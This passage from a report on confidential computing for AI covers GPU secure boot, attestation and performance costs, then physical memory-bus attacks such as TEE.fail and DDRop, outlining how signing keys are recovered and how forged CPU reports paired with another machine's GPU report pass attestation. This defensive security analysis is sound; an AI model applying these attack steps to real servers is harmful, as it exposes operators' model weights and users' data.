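The GPU must be running genuine firmware before it can protect anything. On the H100, start-up works as follows:

1. If the server has an external root of trust, a Microchip controller checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor. That processor's read-only code checks it as well.
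2. The driver in the confidential virtual machine puts the firmware for the GPU System Processor in unprotected memory. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first part, checks its signature in case the host has altered it, and lets it run.
3. The first part copies the rest into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.
4. The GPU System Processor starts SEC2, the third security controller.

The description of the last step comes from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer, because the step happens inside the chip, where the researchers could not observe it. The order may differ on Blackwell, where the driver's code suggests that SEC2 can start the GPU System Processor.

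### Forty-four keys

The driver and the GPU System Processor agree on a shared secret through a key exchange similar to the one in TLS. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for authenticating hardware and setting up encrypted sessions with it. Both sides then derive a set of keys from the secret:

| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor | 6 | Commands and replies, some memory transfers, reports of memory faults |
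| SEC2 | 6 | Instructions that start work or erase memory |
| Copy engines | 32 | Bulk data, such as weights and results |

*Copy engines* move data in and out of the GPU. The H100 has eight logical copy engines for secure transfers, and each has one key per direction for ordinary programs and another pair for the driver, for a total of 32 keys. An attacker who obtains one key can read only the traffic it protects, but an attacker who obtains the shared secret can get all 44 keys.

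### Moving data through a staging buffer

The CPU does not let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory, and the GPU does not let the CPU read its *compute protected region*, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. The two sides exchange data through a *staging buffer*, a block of shared memory that the host can also read. Weights reach the GPU in four steps:

1. The virtual machine encrypts a block of weights in its private memory.
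2. It puts the encrypted block in the staging buffer.
3. A copy engine fetches the block over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks and decrypts the block and writes it to the protected region.

Results return the same way in reverse. The data are readable inside the protected region, and the GPU relies on access control to keep others out. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has used the region, the hardware stops that engine from accessing memory outside it, so a program cannot simply write the weights where the host could read them.

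The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds a tag to each message that reveals any alteration. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain how it also stops an attacker from replaying an old message. Both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so a repeated message has the wrong count and fails the check. This gives the link the freshness that confidential virtual machines lack in main memory. The overhead is much lower here because each end needs only one counter per channel.

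Gu and colleagues could not fully confirm their account of how CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs, moves weights and user data, because the relevant software is closed. Later evidence supports their account. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) monitored a virtual machine's decryption software during an 8.25 GiB copy from a GPU. The software decrypted 8.44 GiB in pieces of about 517 KB, which matched the size of the staging buffer.

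### The register firewall

The host could also try to reach the GPU through its *registers*, small storage locations that control the hardware and report its status. On an H100, the CPU accesses them through a 16 MB window of addresses. Confidential mode turns on a firewall that blocks access to most of this window.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with the mode off and then on:

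| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Another value | 7.94% | 0.02% |

The number of locations that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. Some of the remaining locations must stay open so that the host can manage the GPU. NVIDIA has not published what most of the 1,042 do, and the researchers asked the company to explain them. The scan only read the registers, so it does not show which ones the host could change.

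The BMC is another route to the GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU blocks any BMC access that could reach customer data, so the BMC can read only basic health information. The GPU also disables its hardware debug port and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. A separate development mode turns the counters back on, so it is unsuitable for confidential production work.

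### What the host can still see

Encryption hides the contents of a message, but much of NVIDIA's driver software dates from before confidential mode and still leaves other information in shared memory. Gu and colleagues examined six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Path | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Message headers and queue positions are readable and alterable |
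| Memory transfers through the same processor | Timing can reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | The host can see when a new report arrives |
| Unified memory, which moves data automatically between CPU and GPU | SEC2's queue positions and completion signals are unprotected |
| Erasing GPU memory | Commands are readable, and completion signals are alterable |
| CUDA programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

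The command path leaks the most. A table in shared memory lists the address of every part of the command queue, starting with the table's own, so an attacker can find the table by searching memory for a page that contains its own address. The message headers then show when the GPU is handling commands and can help identify their types. The attacker may also be able to repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the queue positions, although the commands' contents stay encrypted.

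For the timing test, the researchers recorded 4,394 memory transfers. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so someone who times the messages can tell large transfers from small ones.

None of these tests recovered a model's weights or a user's prompt. SEC2 checks signatures on its instructions, so it should refuse to run false ones if an attacker redirects it to them. The completion signals have no such protection, so a false signal could in principle make the driver treat memory as erased before it has been. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and queue positions, and either making response times constant or adding random delays.

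### The GPU's attestation report

Before sending weights to the GPU, the virtual machine has to check that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip with approved firmware. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a unique *device identity key* into each GPU. At start-up, the GPU derives a separate attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as DICE does, and certifies that key with the identity key.

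Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, and Gu and colleagues describe the check on Hopper GPUs. The verifier usually runs inside the confidential virtual machine. It sends a nonce and checks the signed report as it would for a TPM, but several steps are specific to NVIDIA:

1. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its attestation and identity keys, and the driver supplies the other three, which lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate.
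2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
3. It asks NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for them, and compares the report's measurements with those values.

The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration setting. If every record matches an allowed value, the user can put the GPU into its ready state, and CUDA programs can start. The records do not identify the model that the GPU will later run, so the virtual machine has to check the model separately, for example by hashing its files.

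A verifier inside the virtual machine is only as reliable as the virtual machine, so the customer must check the CPU's report too. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a remote service that checks both reports together. Two valid reports do not prove that the CPU and GPU are in the same server. Researchers with physical access have passed GPU attestation with a report from another machine.

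NVIDIA plays most of the roles in attesting its GPUs. It makes the chip, certifies the key, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. A customer who uses an independent verifier still depends on NVIDIA for the information the verifier needs.

### Several GPUs at once

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, a much faster connection than PCIe. Confidential computing can now protect several GPUs together. The early software could not, and some papers from 2025 and 2026 still describe this limitation as current.

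| Hardware and mode | GPUs protected together | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard confidential mode | 1 | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted |

NVIDIA released Protected PCIe for general use in April 2025. It gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a Hopper server and encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the CPU, but someone who taps the NVLink connections or switches could read what the GPUs send each other.

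Blackwell has encryption circuits in NVLink, but software support came later. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still listed support for only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. A user later confirmed in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. NVIDIA's July 2026 post lists NVLink encryption for the B200 and B300, and Asad and Grunseid ran their tests on eight B200s with it enabled.

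According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, the company's design for confidential containers requires every GPU in a server to belong to the same virtual machine, so an operator still cannot divide an eight-GPU server among customers.

Confidential mode also makes it harder to spread a model over several servers. Network cards can normally read GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid explain that this mode blocks this access, so the data has to pass through the CPU at both ends. They did not measure the effect on performance.

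Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation, reduces this problem by connecting more GPUs over NVLink. NVIDIA describes the Rubin NVL72, a full rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single security domain. The company promises speeds close to those of an unencrypted rack, but its product page gives no measurements.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, compared confidential and ordinary virtual machines on one server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They kept the disks, GPUs and model files the same within each comparison. They measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

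The GPU's own calculations ran at almost full speed. The delays came from communication, both between the CPU and GPU and among the GPUs.

#### One GPU

Language models read and write text in fragments called *tokens*. *Throughput* is the number of tokens that a server produces per second, usually for many users at once. In the three main single-GPU tests, the loss of throughput depended mostly on the software:

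| Model | Software | Simultaneous requests | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Standard version of SGLang, a program that serves models | 16 to 64 | 34% to 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | The same, without overlap | 16 to 64 | 1.7% to 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | SGLang adapted for confidential mode | 1 to 32 | Less than 1% |

SGLang normally saves time by starting the GPU on the next token while the CPU reads back the current one. In confidential mode, the read goes through the staging buffer and the program waits for it to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. The adapted software restores the overlap by moving the read to a separate thread. Nemotron loses little speed from the wait because its design rules out overlap in any case.

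Users would notice the difference with the standard software. With 64 simultaneous requests, Qwen3-8B took 409 milliseconds to produce its first token instead of 259, and each later token took 8.28 milliseconds instead of 5.48. Nemotron's first token took 1,454 milliseconds instead of 1,421.

A second cost arises each time the CPU tells the GPU to run a piece of work. Each of these *launches* took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, so

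extra time per step ≈ number of launches × 12 microseconds

In a test of Qwen3.5-9B with vLLM, another serving program, each step needed about 185 launches. The formula predicts about 2.2 milliseconds of extra time per step, and the measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Throughput fell by a third.

The formula is less accurate elsewhere. In an artificial test with 181 launches per step, it also predicts an increase of about 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured increase was 3.7 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a minimum and measured about 31 microseconds on a system with all eight GPUs.

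Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a series of launches in what NVIDIA calls a *CUDA graph* and submitting them together. Putting the whole step in one graph reduced the added time in the artificial test from 3.7 milliseconds to 0.09.

#### Several GPUs

Encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs adds overhead that software cannot remove. Asad and Grunseid measured 11% to 18% less bandwidth for direct transfers, although the forum thread describes Blackwell's encryption as running at or near full line speed. They report a 10% loss for two common group operations, but their figures work out to about 16% and 13%. Small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

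The effect on a complete model was smaller, because GPUs spend only part of their time communicating. The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. Each request had 1,024 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens:

| Simultaneous requests | Ordinary mode, tokens per second | Confidential mode, tokens per second | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 892 | 896 | None |
| 16 | 1,703 | 1,644 | 3.4% |
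| 32 | 2,572 | 2,449 | 4.8% |
| 64 | 4,170 | 3,943 | 5.4% |
| 128 | 6,042 | 5,717 | 5.4% |

These figures come from single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points. When the researchers repeated the 32-request test five times in each mode, in two separate sessions, the median losses were 3.6% and 2.8%. On four GPUs, the loss was 1.5%, and throughput was still 94% of that on eight.

The loss is larger for short answers. With 32 requests and 1,024 input tokens, it was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt and much less for each new token, so a long answer spreads the initial overhead over more output.

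Training involves more communication. The researchers report a slowdown of 10% to 13% on eight GPUs, but this range leaves out one of their three results. A 41-billion-parameter model using FP8, a compact number format that speeds up calculation, took 18.0 seconds per step instead of 14.5, or 24% longer.

#### Why published figures disagree

In NVIDIA's test of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300 GPUs, confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average loss of about 4%. Only two of the 14 results reached the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA claims in its headline.

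Other studies of Blackwell report much larger slowdowns. Yin and Wang (2026) found that calculation on a B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but throughput when serving language models fell by 13% to 27%. Restoring a model's *KV cache*, its stored working data from earlier tokens, could take more than twice as long. Tinfoil (2026) found that the delay between tokens rose by about 1% with adapted software, about 30% without it, and more than 100% with few simultaneous requests. Its training tests ran 18% to 32% slower.

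All the studies found that communication was the main source of the slowdown, and the size of the slowdown depends on the software and the workload, so their results are less contradictory than they look. A provider that advertises a performance loss of 1% or 2% should therefore say which software it used, how many requests ran at once and how long the answers were.

Results for the older Hopper GPUs are now mainly of historical interest. On a single H200 running an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, Schambach and colleagues measured a throughput overhead of 63% for single requests and 35% for batches of 64. Asad and Grunseid found an overhead of about 35% on Blackwell with a model of similar size and unadapted software, which suggests that newer hardware alone does not remove the overhead.

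### Direct access and other accelerators

The staging buffer slows transfers between CPU and GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured ordinary transfers to the GPU at 51.6 GB per second and confidential ones at 3.5 to 10, depending on the test. Loading 140 GB of weights would then take 14 to 40 seconds instead of about 3. The delay is negligible if a server loads a model once and runs it for days, but significant if it often moves data between CPU and GPU.

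A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), lets a device read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly. The CPU first authenticates the device and sets up encryption on the PCIe link, and the virtual machine then decides whether to accept it. Intel and AMD have each designed processor features for this. Direct access requires more trust in the GPU, because a compromised GPU could read memory that it can't access when data passes through the staging buffer.

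Blackwell GPUs can support TDISP, but the CPU, firmware and drivers must support it too. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained its first support for encrypted PCIe links and device authentication in February 2026. It was not yet available on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested that summer.

TDISP could also help makers of other accelerators, since it is not specific to NVIDIA. There is much less public information about how those accelerators are protected than there is for NVIDIA's GPUs. Schambach and colleagues list Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Units among the accelerators that are gaining trusted execution environments. Researchers have also proposed such environments for neural processing units, which are chips built for AI calculations, and for GPUs in Arm systems.

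AMD is NVIDIA's most direct competitor in this area. VentureBeat presents AMD's Helios rack as an open-standards alternative to the Rubin NVL72. But there appears to be no outside analysis of its protection comparable to Gu and colleagues' study of the H100, nor any measurements of its speed in confidential mode.

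## Attacks by someone with physical access to the server

In confidential mode, each message between a CPU and an NVIDIA GPU has a tag that reveals changes and a count that reveals repeats. Data moving between a server CPU and its main memory usually has neither. In 2025 and 2026, researchers with brief access to a server's memory slots exploited these missing checks to defeat both Intel's and AMD's confidential computing.

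### Why the memory wires are exposed

A server's main memory comes in modules that plug into slots on the board, so everything the processor writes to it crosses exposed wires. An *interposer*, a small circuit board between a module and its slot, gives an attacker access to those wires. A passive interposer only lets the attacker record the traffic, while an active one also changes it. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 keep their memory inside the chip package, where an interposer cannot reach it.

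The attacker usually also needs control of the server's software, because a processor keeps recently used data in its cache and much of its activity never appears on the wires. Someone who controls the operating system or hypervisor can force the data out to memory at the right moment. Confidential computing already assumes that this software is hostile, so only the physical access goes beyond its usual assumptions.

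Such attacks once looked expensive. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* showed how to infer confidential data from a spell checker and a database protected by Intel's SGX, using the pattern of their memory accesses. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, note that earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, and that companies often argued that attacks of this kind needed a laboratory. Four newer attacks cost far less or used second-hand parts:

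| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | What it does to the traffic | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | DDR4 | Redirects it | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | Second-hand electronics | DDR4 | Records it | SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Records it | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | DDR5 | Discards writes | Scalable SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

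DDR5 is the newer type of memory and the one that current cloud servers use.

### Battering RAM

Battering RAM comes from researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Members of the same team presented BadRAM in 2024, which made two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. An attacker could then use one address to change data that the processor protected at the other. Intel and AMD responded with fixes that check for duplicate addresses when the server starts.

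The Battering RAM interposer gets past these checks because it behaves normally during start-up. The attacker activates it later to redirect protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News (2025), this lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old data.

The processor decrypts the replayed data without an error because its encryption depends on the address it requested. It cannot detect that the board fetched the data from somewhere else.

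On Intel servers, the researchers could read and write anywhere in SGX-protected memory. AMD is more cautious about the danger to SEV-SNP, describing a potential loss of confidentiality and integrity. It says the attacker needs high software privileges as well as access to the motherboard. KU Leuven warns that the attack leaves no trace.

The same redirection does not work on DDR5, which sends commands to the memory in a different format.

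### TEE.fail

The other two attacks of 2025 only recorded traffic. Intel's memory encryption, like AMD's, is *deterministic*, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker who works out which encrypted result belongs to which value can use those matches to read later values without learning the encryption key.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University first used such a dictionary in WireTap, an attack on SGX on servers with DDR4. They extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. They extended the method to DDR5 and confidential virtual machines in TEE.fail.

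#### From repeated values to a private key

The attack on a signing key depends on how processors make elliptic-curve signatures. For each signature, the signing program chooses a secret random number k and uses it only once. If h is the hash of the message, d the private key and n a fixed number that belongs to the curve, the signature consists of two numbers, r and s, with

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

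Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange this to find the private key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

To save time, the program splits k into short groups of bits and uses each group to pick an entry from a precomputed table. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 look-ups. The entries are encrypted in memory, but each one always has the same ciphertext at a given address. The researchers matched the program's encrypted choices to their dictionary and recovered k from a single signature, one group at a time.

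Chuang and colleagues also recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor. OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the key is, which defeats attackers who measure time but not those who compare encrypted values. AMD's ciphertext hiding did not prevent this because it restricts only the hypervisor and does not protect data on the wires.

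#### The software side

The researchers' equipment could monitor only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX. They therefore changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on the module they were monitoring. They also flushed the processor's caches and controlled the protected program's progress to match their recordings.

They tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds the fourth generation and Xeon 6 to the list of affected products.

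### What a stolen attestation key allows

Chuang and colleagues extracted the *Provisioning Certification Key*, on which both SGX and TDX attestation depend, from Intel servers. Intel certifies this key for each processor, and the key certifies a second key that signs attestation reports. With the first key, the researchers could certify a signing key of their own and use it to sign any report they liked. They extracted the key from machines that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", so insisting on the latest firmware would not have protected a customer.

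A stolen attestation key can do more damage than a stolen disk key, which exposes one disk and whose owner can limit the damage by choosing a new key. An attacker with the attestation key can vouch for any number of unprotected computers, anywhere, and no longer needs the interposer. Customers see a valid report of approved software and send their secrets. Changing those secrets does not help, because customers would send the new ones to the attacker too. The false reports remain acceptable until Intel revokes the certificate, which it has no reason to do unless someone discovers the theft.

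The researchers' targets included BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system. BuilderNet uses TDX and handles millions of dollars each month. A dishonest operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users for profit without being detected.

The researchers separately attacked Secret, a network that runs confidential contracts under SGX. They recorded one participant's key directly from the protected program, which gave them the master key that all the participants share. Protecting Intel's attestation key more strongly would not have prevented this attack.

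#### Passing NVIDIA's attestation with another computer's GPU

TEE.fail also defeated GPU attestation, although the researchers did not extract any key from a GPU. They tested dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications under TDX. An attack on an AI service works like this:

1. The attacker runs the service in an ordinary, unprotected virtual machine.
2. The attacker uses the stolen Intel key to sign a TDX report that describes a protected machine with approved software.
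3. When the customer asks for proof of the GPU, the attacker presents a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer.
4. Both reports pass, and the customer sends prompts or weights to the unprotected machine.

NVIDIA's signature is valid because a real GPU produced the report. The customer relies on the confidential virtual machine to collect the GPU report from its own GPU, but the customer can't verify that this virtual machine exists once the attacker can forge the CPU's report.

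The researchers used the method on a tool for hosting programming notebooks and on a chat interface for language models. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected.

### DDRop

TEE.fail let attackers read data on DDR5 servers but not change it. In September 2026, researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, the first active interposer attack on DDR5. It makes the memory module discard a write without informing the processor. The old value stays at the same address and still decrypts correctly, so the processor accepts it as current.

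De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, put the cost of materials for the DDRop board at $159. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice. The DDRop board runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. After that single visit, someone who controls the hypervisor and the start-up firmware can carry out the rest of the attack in software. The attack does not require a bug in the customer's virtual machine.

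#### Taking over a TDX server

The most serious results concern Intel's TDX. For each virtual machine, the TDX module keeps an encrypted *page table* that determines what physical memory the machine can reach. When the module sets up a new part of this table, it first writes empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the memory still contains data the attacker prepared earlier, which the processor treats as genuine entries. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address on the server.

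The researchers used this access in two main ways. In one, they switched on debug mode in another customer's virtual machine. As in Fabricked, each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then copied the machine's memory in readable form and restored the original setting. The virtual machine kept running, and its attestation status did not change.

In the other, they started a virtual machine with software of their choice and replaced its launch measurement with a legitimate virtual machine's. The TDX module signed a valid report containing the false measurement.

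TDX has an optional mode that adds a cryptographic check to memory. It stops only one of these attacks:

| Result | Default mode | With the cryptographic check |
|---|---|---|
| Debug mode in another customer's machine | Works | Blocked |
| False measurement for the attacker's own machine | Works | Works |

The check detects changes made with the wrong encryption key. In the second attack, the attacker owns the virtual machine, so the changes use the right key and the check does not detect them.

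SC Media reports that the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited and that no simple software patch is possible. This makes DDRop harder to deal with than Fabricked, which has similar results but could be fixed by AMD with new firmware.

### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD deny that these attacks violate their security guarantees. Intel points out that it explained in 2021 that, against someone with physical access, its memory encryption provides limited confidentiality and no protection against alteration or replay. Intel therefore did not plan to assign WireTap or Battering RAM a public vulnerability number. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD similarly declines to provide any mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way.

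The technical introduction *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) argues that the attacks confirm that physical access belongs outside the threat model. It also points out that the company that owns the hardware usually runs the hypervisor too, so the customer has to trust it as the hardware's owner while distrusting it as the hypervisor's operator.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. The threats they list are technicians and contractors with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel a provider to grant access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, agrees that physical access is exactly the threat these systems are supposed to address.

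The chipmakers did document this limit, and it makes some sense to trust the people with physical access to the servers but not those who run the software. A remote intruder or a dishonest software administrator may control the hypervisor but be unable to enter the building, and confidential computing is still useful against both. It offers much less protection against the provider as a whole, because the same management or court order can cover both the software and the racks.

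The chipmakers' assumption fails in many cryptocurrency networks. Chuang and colleagues explain that these networks often let anyone join from any location by presenting a valid report. The person with the strongest motive to cheat may therefore have the server at home.

Chipmakers sometimes address attacks that fall outside their threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another physical attack, which could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD considered it out of scope too, but released mitigations as an extra layer of defence. The memory attacks are harder to fix because the weakness is in circuits that the companies cannot easily change.

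### Keeping attackers away from the hardware

The main defence for existing servers is a guarded building. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes a way to certify private software without publishing it, recommends that a neutral third party host the protected machines, because the developer might want to forge a certificate and a host with its own interests might want to steal the developer's code. Large cloud companies are suitable hosts because they control access tightly and often do not disclose where their data centres are.

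This works only if the host is neutral. A cloud company that sells its own AI models might benefit from a competitor's weights. Guards also offer little protection against an employee whose job includes replacing memory modules. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests that an outside party could certify the site and that intrusion sensors could detect access to the machines, as Apple does.

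#### Lists of known processors

As with TPMs, a verifier can keep a list of machines and reject reports from any others. Intel's reports contain an identifier unique to each processor, and Intel says that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. If someone extracts a key from a server at home, a verifier with such a list will reject every report signed with that key, because that server is not on the list.

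The list fails if an insider extracts a key from a processor on it, because the insider can then use that processor's identity on a computer elsewhere. Someone also has to update the list whenever the provider replaces a processor, and decide who may add processors to it.

#### Proof of location

Users of an AI service usually deal with the company that runs it, not the cloud provider that hosts it. Attestation does not reveal a server's location, so users cannot tell who guards it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second report to show that the server belongs to a known cloud provider.

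Their system requires evidence from two sources. Intel's keys authenticate the confidential virtual machine, while the cloud provider certifies a TPM in its server or a virtual TPM linked to it. Both sources record measurements of the virtual machine's firmware, kernel and other software, so a verifier can compare them. The system also links the two reports from inside the virtual machine, to prevent an attacker from combining a TDX report from one computer with a TPM report from another.

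When a customer rents a server without the provider's hypervisor, dynamic launch also measures the hypervisor the customer installs. The virtual TPM's signing key is sealed to those measurements, so an altered host cannot access the key.

Rezabek and colleagues built the system for Intel servers in Google Cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP has no registers for measurements of software that loads after launch, so it cannot yet support the system.

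The design assumes that the provider will not attack its own servers, since the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. This is plausible when a large company serves an ordinary customer, but less so if a government secretly orders the attack. Proof of location therefore helps users who trust the cloud provider but distrust the company renting its servers, not customers who mainly fear the provider.

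Several cryptocurrency projects began to add location checks or lists of processors after TEE.fail, according to Chuang and colleagues.

### Changing the hardware

Start-up checks are a weak defence. The checks introduced after BadRAM detect memory that already behaves wrongly, but an attacker can leave an interposer inactive until the checks have finished. A memory speed test might detect equipment like TEE.fail's, which slows the memory, but not a board that runs at full speed. A server could repeat its tests while running, although an attacker who can switch the board on and off could try to avoid detection.

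Intel recommends the optional cryptographic check as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models. The check does not stop TEE.fail, because that attack records traffic without changing anything in memory.

SecurityWeek lists several countermeasures to WireTap. One is for programs to mix random data into each encrypted block, which makes recording less useful because equal values no longer look equal. Another is to encrypt the signature in the attestation report, since an attacker who has learned k still needs the signature to calculate the private key. Both require changes to software, and random data that fills half of each block doubles the memory needed for the same information.

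A complete solution needs encryption that gives a different result each time the same data are encrypted, and a check that the data are current. The original SGX had both, but only for a small amount of memory. *TEE Anchor* explains that removing deterministic encryption means changing the encryption circuits inside the CPU, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot do this on existing processors with a microcode update. The researchers therefore expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

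Chipmakers can build stronger physical protection when customers pay for it. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a new family of AMD chips with a layer of sensors on the back that detects physical attacks. But these are specialized chips for uses such as defence and networking, not server CPUs, and AMD does not expect to have samples until the second half of 2027. The sensors protect the silicon, so a similar layer on a server processor would not by itself secure the wires to its memory.

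## Protecting model weights, prompts and outputs in practice

Despite the physical attacks, companies already use confidential computing to run valuable models on servers they do not control. Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI company's model on patient records. If the company runs the model and sells access over the internet, it keeps the weights but receives the records. If it gives the hospital the weights, the records stay in the hospital, but anyone who controls the server can copy the model. NVIDIA proposes that the company instead send encrypted weights to the hospital's server and release the key only after the server passes attestation.

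Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes three parties to such a service: the model owner, the data owner and the server provider. Here the hospital is both the data owner and the server provider.

### From encrypted weights to the first prompt

NVIDIA's design uses *confidential containers*. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers across many servers. Containers on the same server normally share its operating system, so the server's administrators can look inside them. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that the open-source software Kata Containers instead starts each *pod*, the unit that Kubernetes schedules, in its own small confidential virtual machine.

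The twelve steps in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* come down to eight for the hospital:

| Step | Who carries it out | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sign the container image, encrypt the weights and set the rules for releasing the key | AI company | The hospital trusts the company's code with its records |
| 2. Register reference values for the virtual machine, its policy, the container image and the GPU | Software supplier and hospital | The company trusts these values unless it checks them |
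| 3. Prepare the server and schedule the pod | Hospital | The company relies on the hospital to run the service, but not to keep the weights secret |
| 4. Start and measure the virtual machine | Hospital's server | Both trust the CPU's manufacturer |
| 5. Request the key and send new evidence about the CPU, GPU and software | Software in the virtual machine | Both trust the CPU's manufacturer and NVIDIA |
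| 6. Check the evidence and release the key | Company's key service | The hospital relies on the company to keep releasing the key |
| 7. Decrypt and load the weights | Software in the virtual machine | The company trusts the approved software not to leak them |
| 8. Accept prompts | Model server | Users trust whoever checked the server |

The second step needs care because the hospital, which the company does not trust with the weights, supplies some of the values that the company's verifier will use to check the hospital's server. A dishonest administrator could submit the hash of altered software. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* therefore puts the AI company, or an organization it hires, in charge of the verifier, the reference values and the key service. The company can check each value before accepting it.

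According to NVIDIA, the open-source key service, Trustee, refuses any request without valid evidence. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists cases to test before real use. The pod must not receive the key if its image or policy is unapproved, someone has changed its launch settings, the GPU is not in confidential mode, or the certificates needed for the check have expired.

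Trustee uses NVIDIA's online service as its verifier by default, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, so an outage there could prevent a model from starting. Intel's attestation service also forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA, but customers can choose a local verifier instead.

The hospital takes a risk too, because the company's code handles patient records inside a virtual machine that the hospital cannot inspect. The hospital still decides which data go in, where the answers go and what the service may log. The virtual machine also helps protect the hospital's server from the company's code, which might be malicious.

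These steps give proof to the AI company, but not to a doctor who is about to type a prompt. The doctor's software can check the server's evidence itself or have a proxy do it. Cohere, which sells language models, uses a proxy that verifies the CPU and GPU before it forwards requests. The proxy encrypts the requests with keys that the confidential virtual machines generate, so equipment between the proxy and those machines cannot read them. Users have to trust the proxy because it handles their prompts before encrypting them.

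#### When the customer owns the building

According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the first general release of this architecture came out in May 2026. It is free for research but requires a licence for production use. The release supports AMD and Intel server processors with NVIDIA's H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition GPUs.

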